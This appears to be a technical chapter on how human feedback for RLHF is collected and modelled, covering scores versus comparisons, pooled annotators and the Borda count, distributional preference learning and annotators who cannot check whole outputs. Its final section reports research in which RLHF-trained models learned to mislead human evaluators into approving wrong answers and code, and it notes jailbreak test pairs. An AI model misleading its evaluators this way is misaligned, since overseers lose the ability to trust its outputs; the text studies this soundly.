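The reversed pairs were also close in quality. Their pooled scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points for pairs where both protocols produced the same winner. A single worker's score typically differed from the pooled score by 1.08 points, so ordinary differences between raters could have reversed many of these pairs. When both protocols produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. This is close to the 68.0% agreement in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the same people answered the same question twice, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because of pooling and the treatment of ties.

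Differences between people can't explain the GPT-3.5-Turbo results, since one model gave both kinds of feedback. The model's many ties make the overall figure hard to interpret, but its scores and comparisons favored opposite responses in 8.9% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's scores and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

### What the annotators said they were judging

Bansal and colleagues believe that people apply different criteria under the two protocols. To investigate, they asked separate groups of workers to explain their scores and comparisons for 50 instructions.

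One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling" and naming two people once each. Neither output complied. The first was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges, and the second was a rambling story about sharing an orange. Two of the three people who compared the outputs preferred the story, and one of them explained that it was a kind of riddle while the question was boring. People who scored each output on its own checked it against the instruction. They gave the story a 2, citing its length and repeated names, and the short question a 4.

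In another case, the instruction was to explain what the game series *Age of Empires* is, using a supplied passage. All three people who compared the outputs preferred the one that copied the passage, because it contained more detail. Those who scored that output on its own gave it a 4, and some objected that it merely repeated the source. The other output received a 5.

The explanations show that criteria can differ, but they are selected examples from different people, so they don't show how often this happens or whether one person would change criteria. They also don't support a general rule about which criterion goes with which protocol. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser outputs higher and favour accuracy when comparing, but in the orange example the people comparing outputs preferred the denser one.

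### Judging an output alone

The scoring guidelines defined a 7 as an output that the annotator could not think of a way to improve. An annotator who sees only the reply "About six minutes." to the question about soft-boiled eggs might give it a 7. The same reply looks incomplete next to an answer that also says to cool the egg under the tap. About 80% of the human scores in the experiment were above 4, and many were 7, which leaves little room to distinguish good outputs.

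To test the effect of seeing outputs together, Bansal and colleagues collected a third kind of feedback, in which the annotator saw both outputs and scored each from 1 to 7. When converted to preferences, these scores disagreed with the scores for outputs seen alone in 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of scores used the same scale, so the disagreement can't come from asking for a number instead of a choice. Either seeing the second output changes how people score the first, or scores from 1 to 7 vary so much that any repetition would produce about this much disagreement. The researchers favour the first explanation, but separating the two would again require repeating the scoring of outputs seen alone.

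Psychologists have documented similar reversals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the other a higher number. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper distinguishes a weak preference, such as choosing A in 75% of contexts, from answers that change systematically with features such as wording or order. To detect an effect of the protocol, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else fixed.

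### The better model depends on how people judge

Bansal and colleagues next tested whether the protocol affects which model looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 outputs, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected outputs against those of an older OpenAI model, again either by comparing outputs or by scoring them. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

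| How people judged | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two outputs | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Scoring each output alone | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons was ahead by 5.9 points when people compared outputs, but training on scores was ahead by 0.7 points when people scored them. A developer's conclusion about which training data is best would therefore depend on the evaluation protocol.

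This is stronger evidence of a protocol effect than the 59.4% disagreement. Random labelling errors would make a reward model worse, but they wouldn't make it do better under the protocol that matches its training data. The human result is still uncertain, because each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator, including in a test that converted the scores to comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss. In that test, the reward model trained on comparisons led by 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared outputs, and trailed by 42% to 46% when GPT-3.5-Turbo scored them. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so its evaluations may simply have favoured outputs that fit its own labelling patterns.

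### Later tests of scores against comparisons

A study with much stronger outputs and expert annotators also found a large difference between protocols. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 tasks. The researchers prompted the model to write at three levels of quality, so they could test the lawyers' judgments against an intended order. The lawyers alternated between comparing documents and scoring them with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. The same group therefore gave both kinds of feedback, though no lawyer judged the same task in both ways.

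Comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, with ties counting as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes. A rubric is more detailed than a single score from 1 to 7, so this experiment does not directly repeat the 2023 one. Some of the gap may also reflect how well these rubrics matched the qualities the researchers varied.

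Length accounts for part of the result. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after reversing which document was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, and removing that share would lower 66.9% to about 56%. The lawyers may have used length as a shortcut, but thorough legal analysis also tends to be longer, and the experiment can't fully separate these two explanations.

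Comparisons do worse when eye-catching features have nothing to do with quality. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) added such features to outputs and had language models judge them. The additions reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. Forced choices can also exaggerate tiny differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two answers differed by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. When asked to compare them, it still picked a winner, and often picked the other answer when asked again. Both studies tested only models as judges, so people may be less easily distracted.

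### Changing the protocol while the reward stays fixed

All these experiments compare formats, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) kept the format fixed and changed what annotators saw, what they were taught or how the question was worded. Participants watched pairs of short paths in a grid game, where a van loses points for each move, can collect coins and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Everyone first learned how many points each event was worth, so the researchers knew the reward behind their choices.

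People can use the same reward to compare paths in different ways. Suppose each move costs 1 point and the destination, six moves away, is worth 50. One path makes three moves directly towards it and so far has −3 points. Another makes three moves and collects a coin worth 1 point, for a total of −2, but ends seven moves from the destination. Someone who counts the points so far prefers the second path, while someone who considers the best possible final total prefers the first, which can still reach −3 + 47 = 44. The second can reach only −2 + 43 = 41, and this 3-point shortfall is its regret.

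With the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, counting points gives the second path a 73% chance of being chosen, since σ(1) = 0.73. Using regret gives the first path a 95% chance, since σ(3) = 0.95. The researchers tried to move people's choices towards one rule or the other, then measured how well that rule predicted their choices.

| Change to the protocol | Rule encouraged | Participants (changed / unchanged protocol) | Choices fit the rule better? |
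|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity beside each path | Points so far | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use the rule | Points so far | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to another game | Points so far | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Change only the question | Points so far | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
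| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |

The training was close to an instruction to follow the rule. Participants practised the rule, received corrections and then answered questions such as "which path has the highest score so far?" Their choices followed the rule even when they had doubts about it. Those who had learned to count points rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned the regret rule.

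The wording test compared a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with questions that asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The effects were small, and the evidence is weak because the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for inattention or poor understanding of the game, and the statistical test treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50.

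Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people focus on expected results, but the only statistically significant shift was towards regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that people who have learned the same reward can give different feedback because of the protocol alone. They also point out that most feedback on language models concerns single replies, for which these rules largely coincide. Their experiments therefore don't show how much the wording of a question changes judgements of text.

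### The protocol as part of the feedback function

The disagreement between scores and comparisons doesn't contradict the definition of feedback as a family of functions, because the two come from different members of the family. The results instead challenge an extra assumption that developers make when they convert one into the other:

h_compare(x, A, B) = "first" whenever h_score(x, A) > h_score(x, B)

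Nothing in the definition guarantees this.

The definition also needs a way to distinguish differently worded questions. "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" both apply to an input and two outputs and have the same possible answers. If someone answers them differently for the same input and outputs, a single function h(x, A, B) would have to return two values.

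One solution is to add the protocol q as an argument and write h(x, A, B, q). A reward model that receives q can learn from several protocols together and predict the feedback under any one of them. This is easiest when the protocols have the same number of outputs and the same feedback space. Otherwise, it is simpler to define a separate function for each protocol, such as h_score and h_compare, and to test any conversion between them before relying on it.

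A developer can ignore a difference in protocol if it doesn't affect the decision being made. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, annotators score two outputs from 1 to 5 and then say whether one is slightly or much better. Counting strong preferences separately from slight ones didn't change the ranking of the models, so the developers could count both the same way when ranking models.

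Checking this requires a record of the protocol and the reasons for it. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers choose their instructions and answer formats in very different ways, and technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A when asked which reply is more accurate, and 30% choose A when asked which is more enjoyable. If a dataset combines equal numbers of answers to each question but doesn't record the questions, it shows a 55% preference for A. A Bradley-Terry reward model would fit this with a score difference of 0.2, whereas fitting each question separately would give differences of 1.4 and −0.8.

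## Many annotators treated as one function

Annotators can give different answers to the same question about the same outputs. Fernandes and colleagues allow for this by giving each of K annotators a separate function, h₁ to h_K. But most developers put all the answers in one dataset and train a single reward model, which receives the input and the output but not the annotator's identity.

For two outputs A and B, let h_k be 1 if annotator k chooses A and 0 if they choose B. If every annotator is equally likely to judge the pair, a large pooled dataset reveals only the average:

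P(A beats B) = (h₁ + … + h_K) / K

An average of 0.5 can arise in several ways. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would all produce it:

- Everyone wavers, and chooses A half the time.
- Half the annotators always choose A, and the other half always choose B.
- Nobody prefers either output, but the form requires a choice, so everyone picks at random.

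A developer should respond differently to each population. More labels would average out the wavering, separate models would suit the two camps, and a "no preference" option would help the third group. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can tell these populations apart.

Asking the same people twice helps. Let D_different be the chance that two annotators disagree, and D_same the chance that one annotator gives two different answers. Then

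D_different − D_same = τ / 2

where τ measures lasting differences between annotators, from 0 to 1 for an even split. In the population with two camps, different people disagree half the time and nobody changes their mind, so τ is 1. In the other two populations, both chances are one half and τ is 0. Only the "no preference" option separates those two. The formula assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, since people who simply repeat themselves would look more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data.

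### The hidden-context model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the feedback but is not given to the reward model. They write an annotator's utility as u(a, z), where a is an output and z is the hidden context. For a given z, the annotator chooses the output with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. The pooled chance of choosing a over b is then

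p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ · P(u(a, z) = u(b, z))

where the probabilities are over random draws of z.

The hidden context z can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion given in the instructions or a momentary error. If z adds independent, normally distributed noise to each utility, the formula gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that never receives z therefore treats lasting differences in values the same way as brief lapses of attention.

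### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

The Borda count of an output is its average chance of beating an output from the set:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all outputs b

For the comparison of an output with itself, p(a, a) is ½. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons gives output a a higher score than output b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The theorem has five conditions:

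- The set of outputs is finite.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear.
- The order in which annotators see two outputs has no effect.
- The reward model can give each output any score.
- The loss has a minimum. A small penalty on squared scores guarantees one, even if some output wins every comparison.

The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where no small change to any score r(a) can lower it further. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every output a,

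Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

where both sums run over all outputs b and σ is the logistic function. The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for a if it meets every output once. The right side is the number it wins on average among the annotators, which is its Borda count times the number of outputs.

The predicted number of wins for an output with score t is G(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)), and every term of this sum rises with t. An output with a higher score than another therefore has more predicted wins and so a higher Borda count, and vice versa. The penalty on squared scores adds a term proportional to t, which also rises with t, so the order stays the same.

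Real training meets these conditions only roughly, because a neural network cannot set each score independently and annotators see only a few outputs per prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation, with outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's utility equalled its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was twice the number for half the people and 0 for the rest, so the mean utility still equalled the number. At 0.8 the Borda count fell from 0.9 to 0.45, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the mean utility.

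### Grant information for college applicants

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. The company trains it on customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

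Suppose the chatbot can offer essay advice (A) or grant information (B), with these invented utilities:

| | A: essay advice | B: grant information |
|---|---|---|
| High-income users (80%) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Low-income users (20%) | 0 | 2 |
| Mean utility | 0.80 | 1.04 |

Users prefer A to B by 80 to 20, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their comparisons scores A higher by log 4, or about 1.4. B has higher mean utility, because low-income users gain much more from it than the others lose. Comparisons record only which output each user prefers, so the 80 to 20 split would be the same if the grant information were worth 200 to a low-income user.

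Pooled training doesn't always favour the majority's choice either. Suppose the dataset also contains four other outputs, each worth 0.5 to high-income users and 1 to low-income users. Everyone prefers B to these outputs, but only 80% prefer A to them. Against the five other outputs, A wins 0.8 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.0 comparisons on average and B wins 0.2 + 4 × 1 = 4.2. The reward model therefore scores B higher, although 80% of users prefer A to B. How the reward model ranks two outputs can depend on which other outputs the developer included in the dataset.

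Treating many annotators as one function can also make the result worse. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, three outputs have mean utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2. Majority preferences follow the same order, with 60% of people preferring the first output to the second, 60% the first to the third, and 90% the second to the third. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so training ranks the second output highest. The fitted scores are about 1.03, 1.17 and 0, and the reward model predicts that 46% of people prefer the first output to the second, when 60% do.

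Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also produces a policy that follows the Borda count.

Whether mean utility is a better goal is a separate question. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call satisfying users on average a minimal requirement for serving people with diverse preferences, and say it isn't clear whether current methods meet it. Siththaranjan and colleagues think that intense preferences deserve more weight in the college case, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

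### When averaged ratings recover the mean

If users rated each output and their ratings equalled their utilities, the developer could train a reward model by minimising the squared error. The mean of a set of ratings is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them, so the reward model would learn 0.80 for A and 1.04 for B, which is the right order.

This requires all users to rate on a common scale. Suppose instead that everyone gives their preferred output a 7 and the other a 1. High-income users then rate A at 7 and B at 1, and low-income users do the opposite. A averages 5.8 and B averages 2.2, so A ranks first again. The ratings no longer show that one group's preference is slight and the other's is strong.

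Some differences between raters are harmless. If everyone rates every output, a user who adds a point to all their ratings raises all the averages equally. A limited scale can distort the comparison between outputs. If the highest permitted rating were 1, low-income users would have to give B a 1 instead of a 2, and B's lead over A would shrink from 0.24 to 0.04.

Comparisons recover the order of the mean utilities when hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when each output's deviations from its mean utility are independent of the other outputs' deviations and follow the same distribution, with mild restrictions on its shape. Random lapses of attention might meet these conditions, but a user's income does not, because a low income lowers the value of essay advice and raises the value of grant information.

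In general, no method can recover the order of outputs by mean utility from comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to every user, while B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest. B's mean utility is 1, so B is better. If B were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, its mean would be −1 and A would be better. In both cases, half the users prefer A and half prefer B, so even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases.

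### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a dataset mixes two criteria. In Anthropic-HH, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the rest. The dataset's prompts partly reveal which criterion applied, because most harmful requests are in the harmlessness half. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

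They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. A harmful answer often looks more helpful than a refusal, and a single score has to combine the two criteria without any information about which one applied.

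Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method the researchers propose, gives each output a distribution of scores. In one version, the reward model returns a mean m and a standard deviation s for each output, and predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below t. The loss has the same form as in Bradley-Terry training. If the means differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. Inconsistent choices therefore tend to produce wide distributions. A second version gives each output probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores.

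Developers can use the distributions to avoid outputs that score badly on some criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues rank outputs by the first percentile of their scores, which is m − 2.33s for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −1.33 and the refusal's is −0.20, so the refusal ranks higher.

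The table shows results for reward models trained on both kinds of labels. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test pairs in which the reward model scored the more helpful response higher.

| Reward model | Ranking by | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
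| | First percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| | First percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

On jailbreaks, both versions did slightly worse than a single score when outputs were ranked by the mean, so the benefit comes from avoiding outputs with wide distributions. With only 187 pairs, the improvement from 25.1% to 20.3% could easily be chance, but the drop to 13.4% is more convincing. The researchers used the reward models only to score existing responses, not to train a chatbot.

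DPL also detected that the combined data contained hidden context. In the first version, differences between outputs explained 53% of the variance in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

The distributions can show that people disagree about an output, but not who disagrees or why. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, although the same person judges both. In the college example, accurate distributions would lead a cautious developer to choose the grant information, because its worst value is 0.8, while the essay advice's is 0. But an 80-to-20 split between two outputs only determines that the fraction inside Φ is about 0.84, and many combinations of means and standard deviations give that value. DPL needs comparisons with other outputs to choose among those combinations. The impossibility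 result also still applies to the means DPL learns.

### Gaining by misreporting

Because of the link to the Borda count, annotators can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this well-known weakness from earlier work on voting. Suppose three annotators rank three outputs A > B > C, and two rank them B > A > C. If everyone is honest, A wins 3/5 of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, so its score is 3/5 + 1 = 1.6. B's score is 2/5 + 1 = 1.4, and A has the highest score.

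If the two annotators who prefer B claim that C is better than A, B's total stays at 1.4, but A wins only 3/5 of its comparisons with C and its total falls to 1.2. B then has the highest score, although nobody changed their answer about A and B. Checking only the answers to that comparison would not reveal the manipulation.

To use this strategy, annotators need a fair idea of how others will answer and which outputs are close rivals. A contractor who judges isolated pairs knows little about either and usually has no stake in the result. An organised group of users who want a chatbot to favour their views has more reason to try. Siththaranjan and colleagues report no cases of this.

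Annotators can manipulate averaged ratings too, since someone who would honestly give two outputs a 6 and a 5 can give them a 7 and a 1. Developers could also replace the Borda count with another voting rule. The Copeland rule, which counts how many other outputs an output beats by majority, requires only the share of people who prefer one output to the other in each pair. A reward model trained in the usual way doesn't preserve those shares, so the developer would have to train a general preference function to predict them.

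### Identifying hidden types of annotator

When a developer cannot observe annotators' characteristics, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal what types of people they are, and rankings of at least three outputs are necessary. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves the part about pairwise comparisons and takes the part about rankings from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. Raheja and Pochhi misattribute the result to Qin and colleagues.

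The analysis assumes that a person's reward for an output is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary between people. For the negative result, suppose each person makes one comparison. Half the people have weights β and the other half have −β, so each half likes what the other dislikes. If someone in the first half chooses output A over output B with probability 0.88, someone in the second half does so with probability 0.12, and the average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 for every other pair, so the comparisons look the same as they would if nobody cared about any feature.

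Choosing from three outputs can reveal the difference. Suppose the only feature is formality, which is −1 for a casual reply, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a formal one. Half the people give formality a weight of 2, and the rest give it −2. The Plackett-Luce model predicts these first choices:

| | Casual | Neutral | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with weight 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| People with weight −2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
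| Both groups together | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| People with no preference about formality | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When people compare the neutral reply with either one of the alternatives, half choose the neutral reply. When they choose among all three, few pick it, because almost everyone prefers one of the extremes.

The theorem states when choices of this kind reveal the whole distribution of weights in a population. It assumes infinitely many people, each of whom only has to choose the best output from a set once. The other conditions are:

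- Each set contains at least three outputs.
- The outputs' features vary freely over some region around zero, so that the data can separate the effects of different features.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and outputs they see.
- The distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails. Most common distributions, such as the normal, meet this condition.

Users of a deployed assistant violate the independence condition because they write their own prompts. Someone who prefers short answers may also ask simpler questions. Hired annotators who are randomly assigned prompts come closer to meeting the condition.

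Three options are necessary only when each person makes a single choice. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairwise comparisons from the same person can determine that person's weights. The log odds of each choice equal the weighted difference between the two outputs' features, so each pair gives one linear equation. A person with 50 weights would need to compare at least 50 suitably different pairs, and the developer would also have to know the probability of each choice, which a single answer does not show.

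To find the types, Chidambaram and colleagues use EM-DPO, which starts with one policy for each assumed type and repeats two steps. First, it estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts their choices. If one policy gives an annotator's two choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, another gives them 0.3 and 0.4, and the two types are equally common, the annotator has an 82% chance of belonging to the first policy's type. Second, it retrains each policy on all the choices, weighting each choice by the probability that its annotator belongs to that policy's type.

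One experiment simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Ordinary DPO predicted the choices of the two opposite types with 53.2% and 51.2% accuracy. EM-DPO reached 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs of options, and 58.4% for both types with three options. Policies trained with the correct types reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so EM-DPO achieved only part of the accuracy gain possible when the types are known.

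EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy and ordinary DPO 73.0% on simulated annotators from four countries, each answering 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO also has to train and store a policy for every type of annotator, and its result can depend on how it first assigns annotators to types. The developer has to choose the number of types, although real preferences probably vary continuously.

### How much annotators differ

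Measuring disagreement directly requires a dataset that records who gave each answer and has several people judge the same outputs. Few datasets do both. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) links feedback to individual participants, but each conversation has only one participant. Two participants may therefore give different ratings because they want different things or because they saw different replies. Developers can use PRISM to study individuals, but not to count how often people disagree about the same reply.

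MultiPref, another dataset from 2024, does allow such a count. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses it to test whether the choice of annotators matters. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so each group's majority view often depended on how Jha broke ties. The two groups named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

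The most reliable figures come from the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting ties as verdicts, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha found a similar rate for MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

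These figures do not show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose all four people were the same kind of annotator, and each had an 82% chance of choosing the better output. When the members of each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs would still choose opposite outputs about 9% of the time by chance. Two such annotators would agree 70% of the time, close to the agreement that OpenAI's teams measured. To isolate the effect of expertise, Jha would need to compare two pairs from the same group.

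The choice of group mattered less for the ranking of models. Expert and crowd labels put the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out when averaged. Switching groups still changed each model's win rate by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the order of at least two models in 28% of rankings of six models, 86% of rankings of ten and almost all rankings of twenty.

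The choice of annotators can also change which automated judge agrees best with the labels. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the same items, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who reports how often an automated judge agrees with people should also report who those people were. Jha suspects that training reward models on individual labels has a similar problem, but did not test this.

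### Separate functions and reliability weights

The most direct fix is to learn a separate function for each annotator or group of annotators. A developer can give the reward model the annotator's identity k as an extra argument, so that it learns r(x, y, k), or train one reward model for each group. In the college example, a model given each user's income could recommend grant information to low-income users and essay advice to the others.

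Distinguishing between annotators takes more data, because each annotator or group must supply enough comparisons. If a reward model needs about 1,000 comparisons to do better than chance, as a finding cited by Fernandes and colleagues suggests, 40 separate reward models would need 40,000. A shared model that takes the annotator's identity as an input can learn what annotators have in common, so it needs fewer comparisons from each. It still has no information about a new user, and developers have to store personal information to use it.

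A developer who wants a single policy for everyone must also combine the separate scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* recommends the average reward across types of user, and finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve the result. But Bradley-Terry scores reflect how consistently a person chooses, which may differ from how much they care. Someone who chooses A over B every time gets a larger score difference than someone who chooses A 73% of the time, even if the second person would gain more from A. Averaging these scores therefore again assumes that they are on a common scale.

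Reliability weights need less data because they add only one number per annotator. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a shared reward model with

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k · (r(A) − r(B)))

where α_k is the annotator's trust value. If A scores 1 point higher than B, an annotator with a trust value of 2 chooses A 88% of the time. One with a value of 0 chooses at random, and one with a value of −1 chooses A only 27% of the time. Training learns the trust values and the reward together. It can ignore random answers and reverse those of an annotator who consistently prefers the worse output. The annotators do not have to judge the same pairs.

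Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data alone cannot show which annotators are reliable and which are answering backwards. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, their method found the correct sign about 99% of the time. They also tested it on simulated control tasks, but not on language.

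Assuming one shared reward is a serious problem when annotators disagree for good reasons. If the college chatbot's users compared only essay advice and grant information, low-income users would consistently oppose the majority and receive a negative trust value. The reward model would then treat their choice of grant information as evidence that essay advice is better. If they agreed with the majority on most other questions, their trust value would probably stay positive, but the model would still treat their answers about grants as errors.

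## Annotators who cannot check the whole output

The feedback function h(x, y) takes the whole output y, but an annotator can judge only what they manage to read, understand and verify. Let O(y) be what the annotator observes of the output. The feedback is then

h(x, y) = g(x, O(y))

where g is the annotator's rule for turning an observation into a feedback value. For a long report, O(y) might be the summary and a few pages. For a program, it might be the results of some test runs.

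If two outputs look the same to an annotator, so that O(y₁) = O(y₂), the formula gives them the same feedback. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list. Programs A and B both go through the list and keep track of the largest number so far, but A starts from 0 and B starts from the first number in the list.

| List | Correct answer | Program A | Program B | Does the annotator see this test? |
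|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| −4, −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | No |

An annotator who relies on the visible tests sees two passes for each program, so can only guess or declare a tie when asked to compare them. More labels or written critiques from people who see the same tests would not help, because they would rest on the same observation. Someone who reads the code might notice that A starts from 0, so O depends on the annotator as well as the output. Here the annotator lacks information about the output, which is the reverse of the hidden-context problem, where the reward model lacks information that affects the annotators' answers.

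Training on such feedback can make approval a worse guide to correctness. Suppose the policy initially writes program A 30% of the time, program B 10%, and programs that fail the visible tests 60%. A and B earn the same reward, so training with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps their ratio at three to one. If training eliminates the visibly failing programs, the policy writes A 75% of the time and B 25%.

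| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs approved | 40% | 100% |
| Programs that are correct | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong programs approved | 33% | 100% |

The annotators are as careful as before, but training has removed the errors they could see and kept the ones they could not.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge two kinds of output. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, it wrote a Python program. Both tests have known answers, so the researchers could count how often people approved a wrong output.

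The 35 evaluators for the reading test were experienced readers, and many described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

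The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with three rewards. For the reading test, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments in that task, and another on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so it depended on roughly what an evaluator would observe.

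| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

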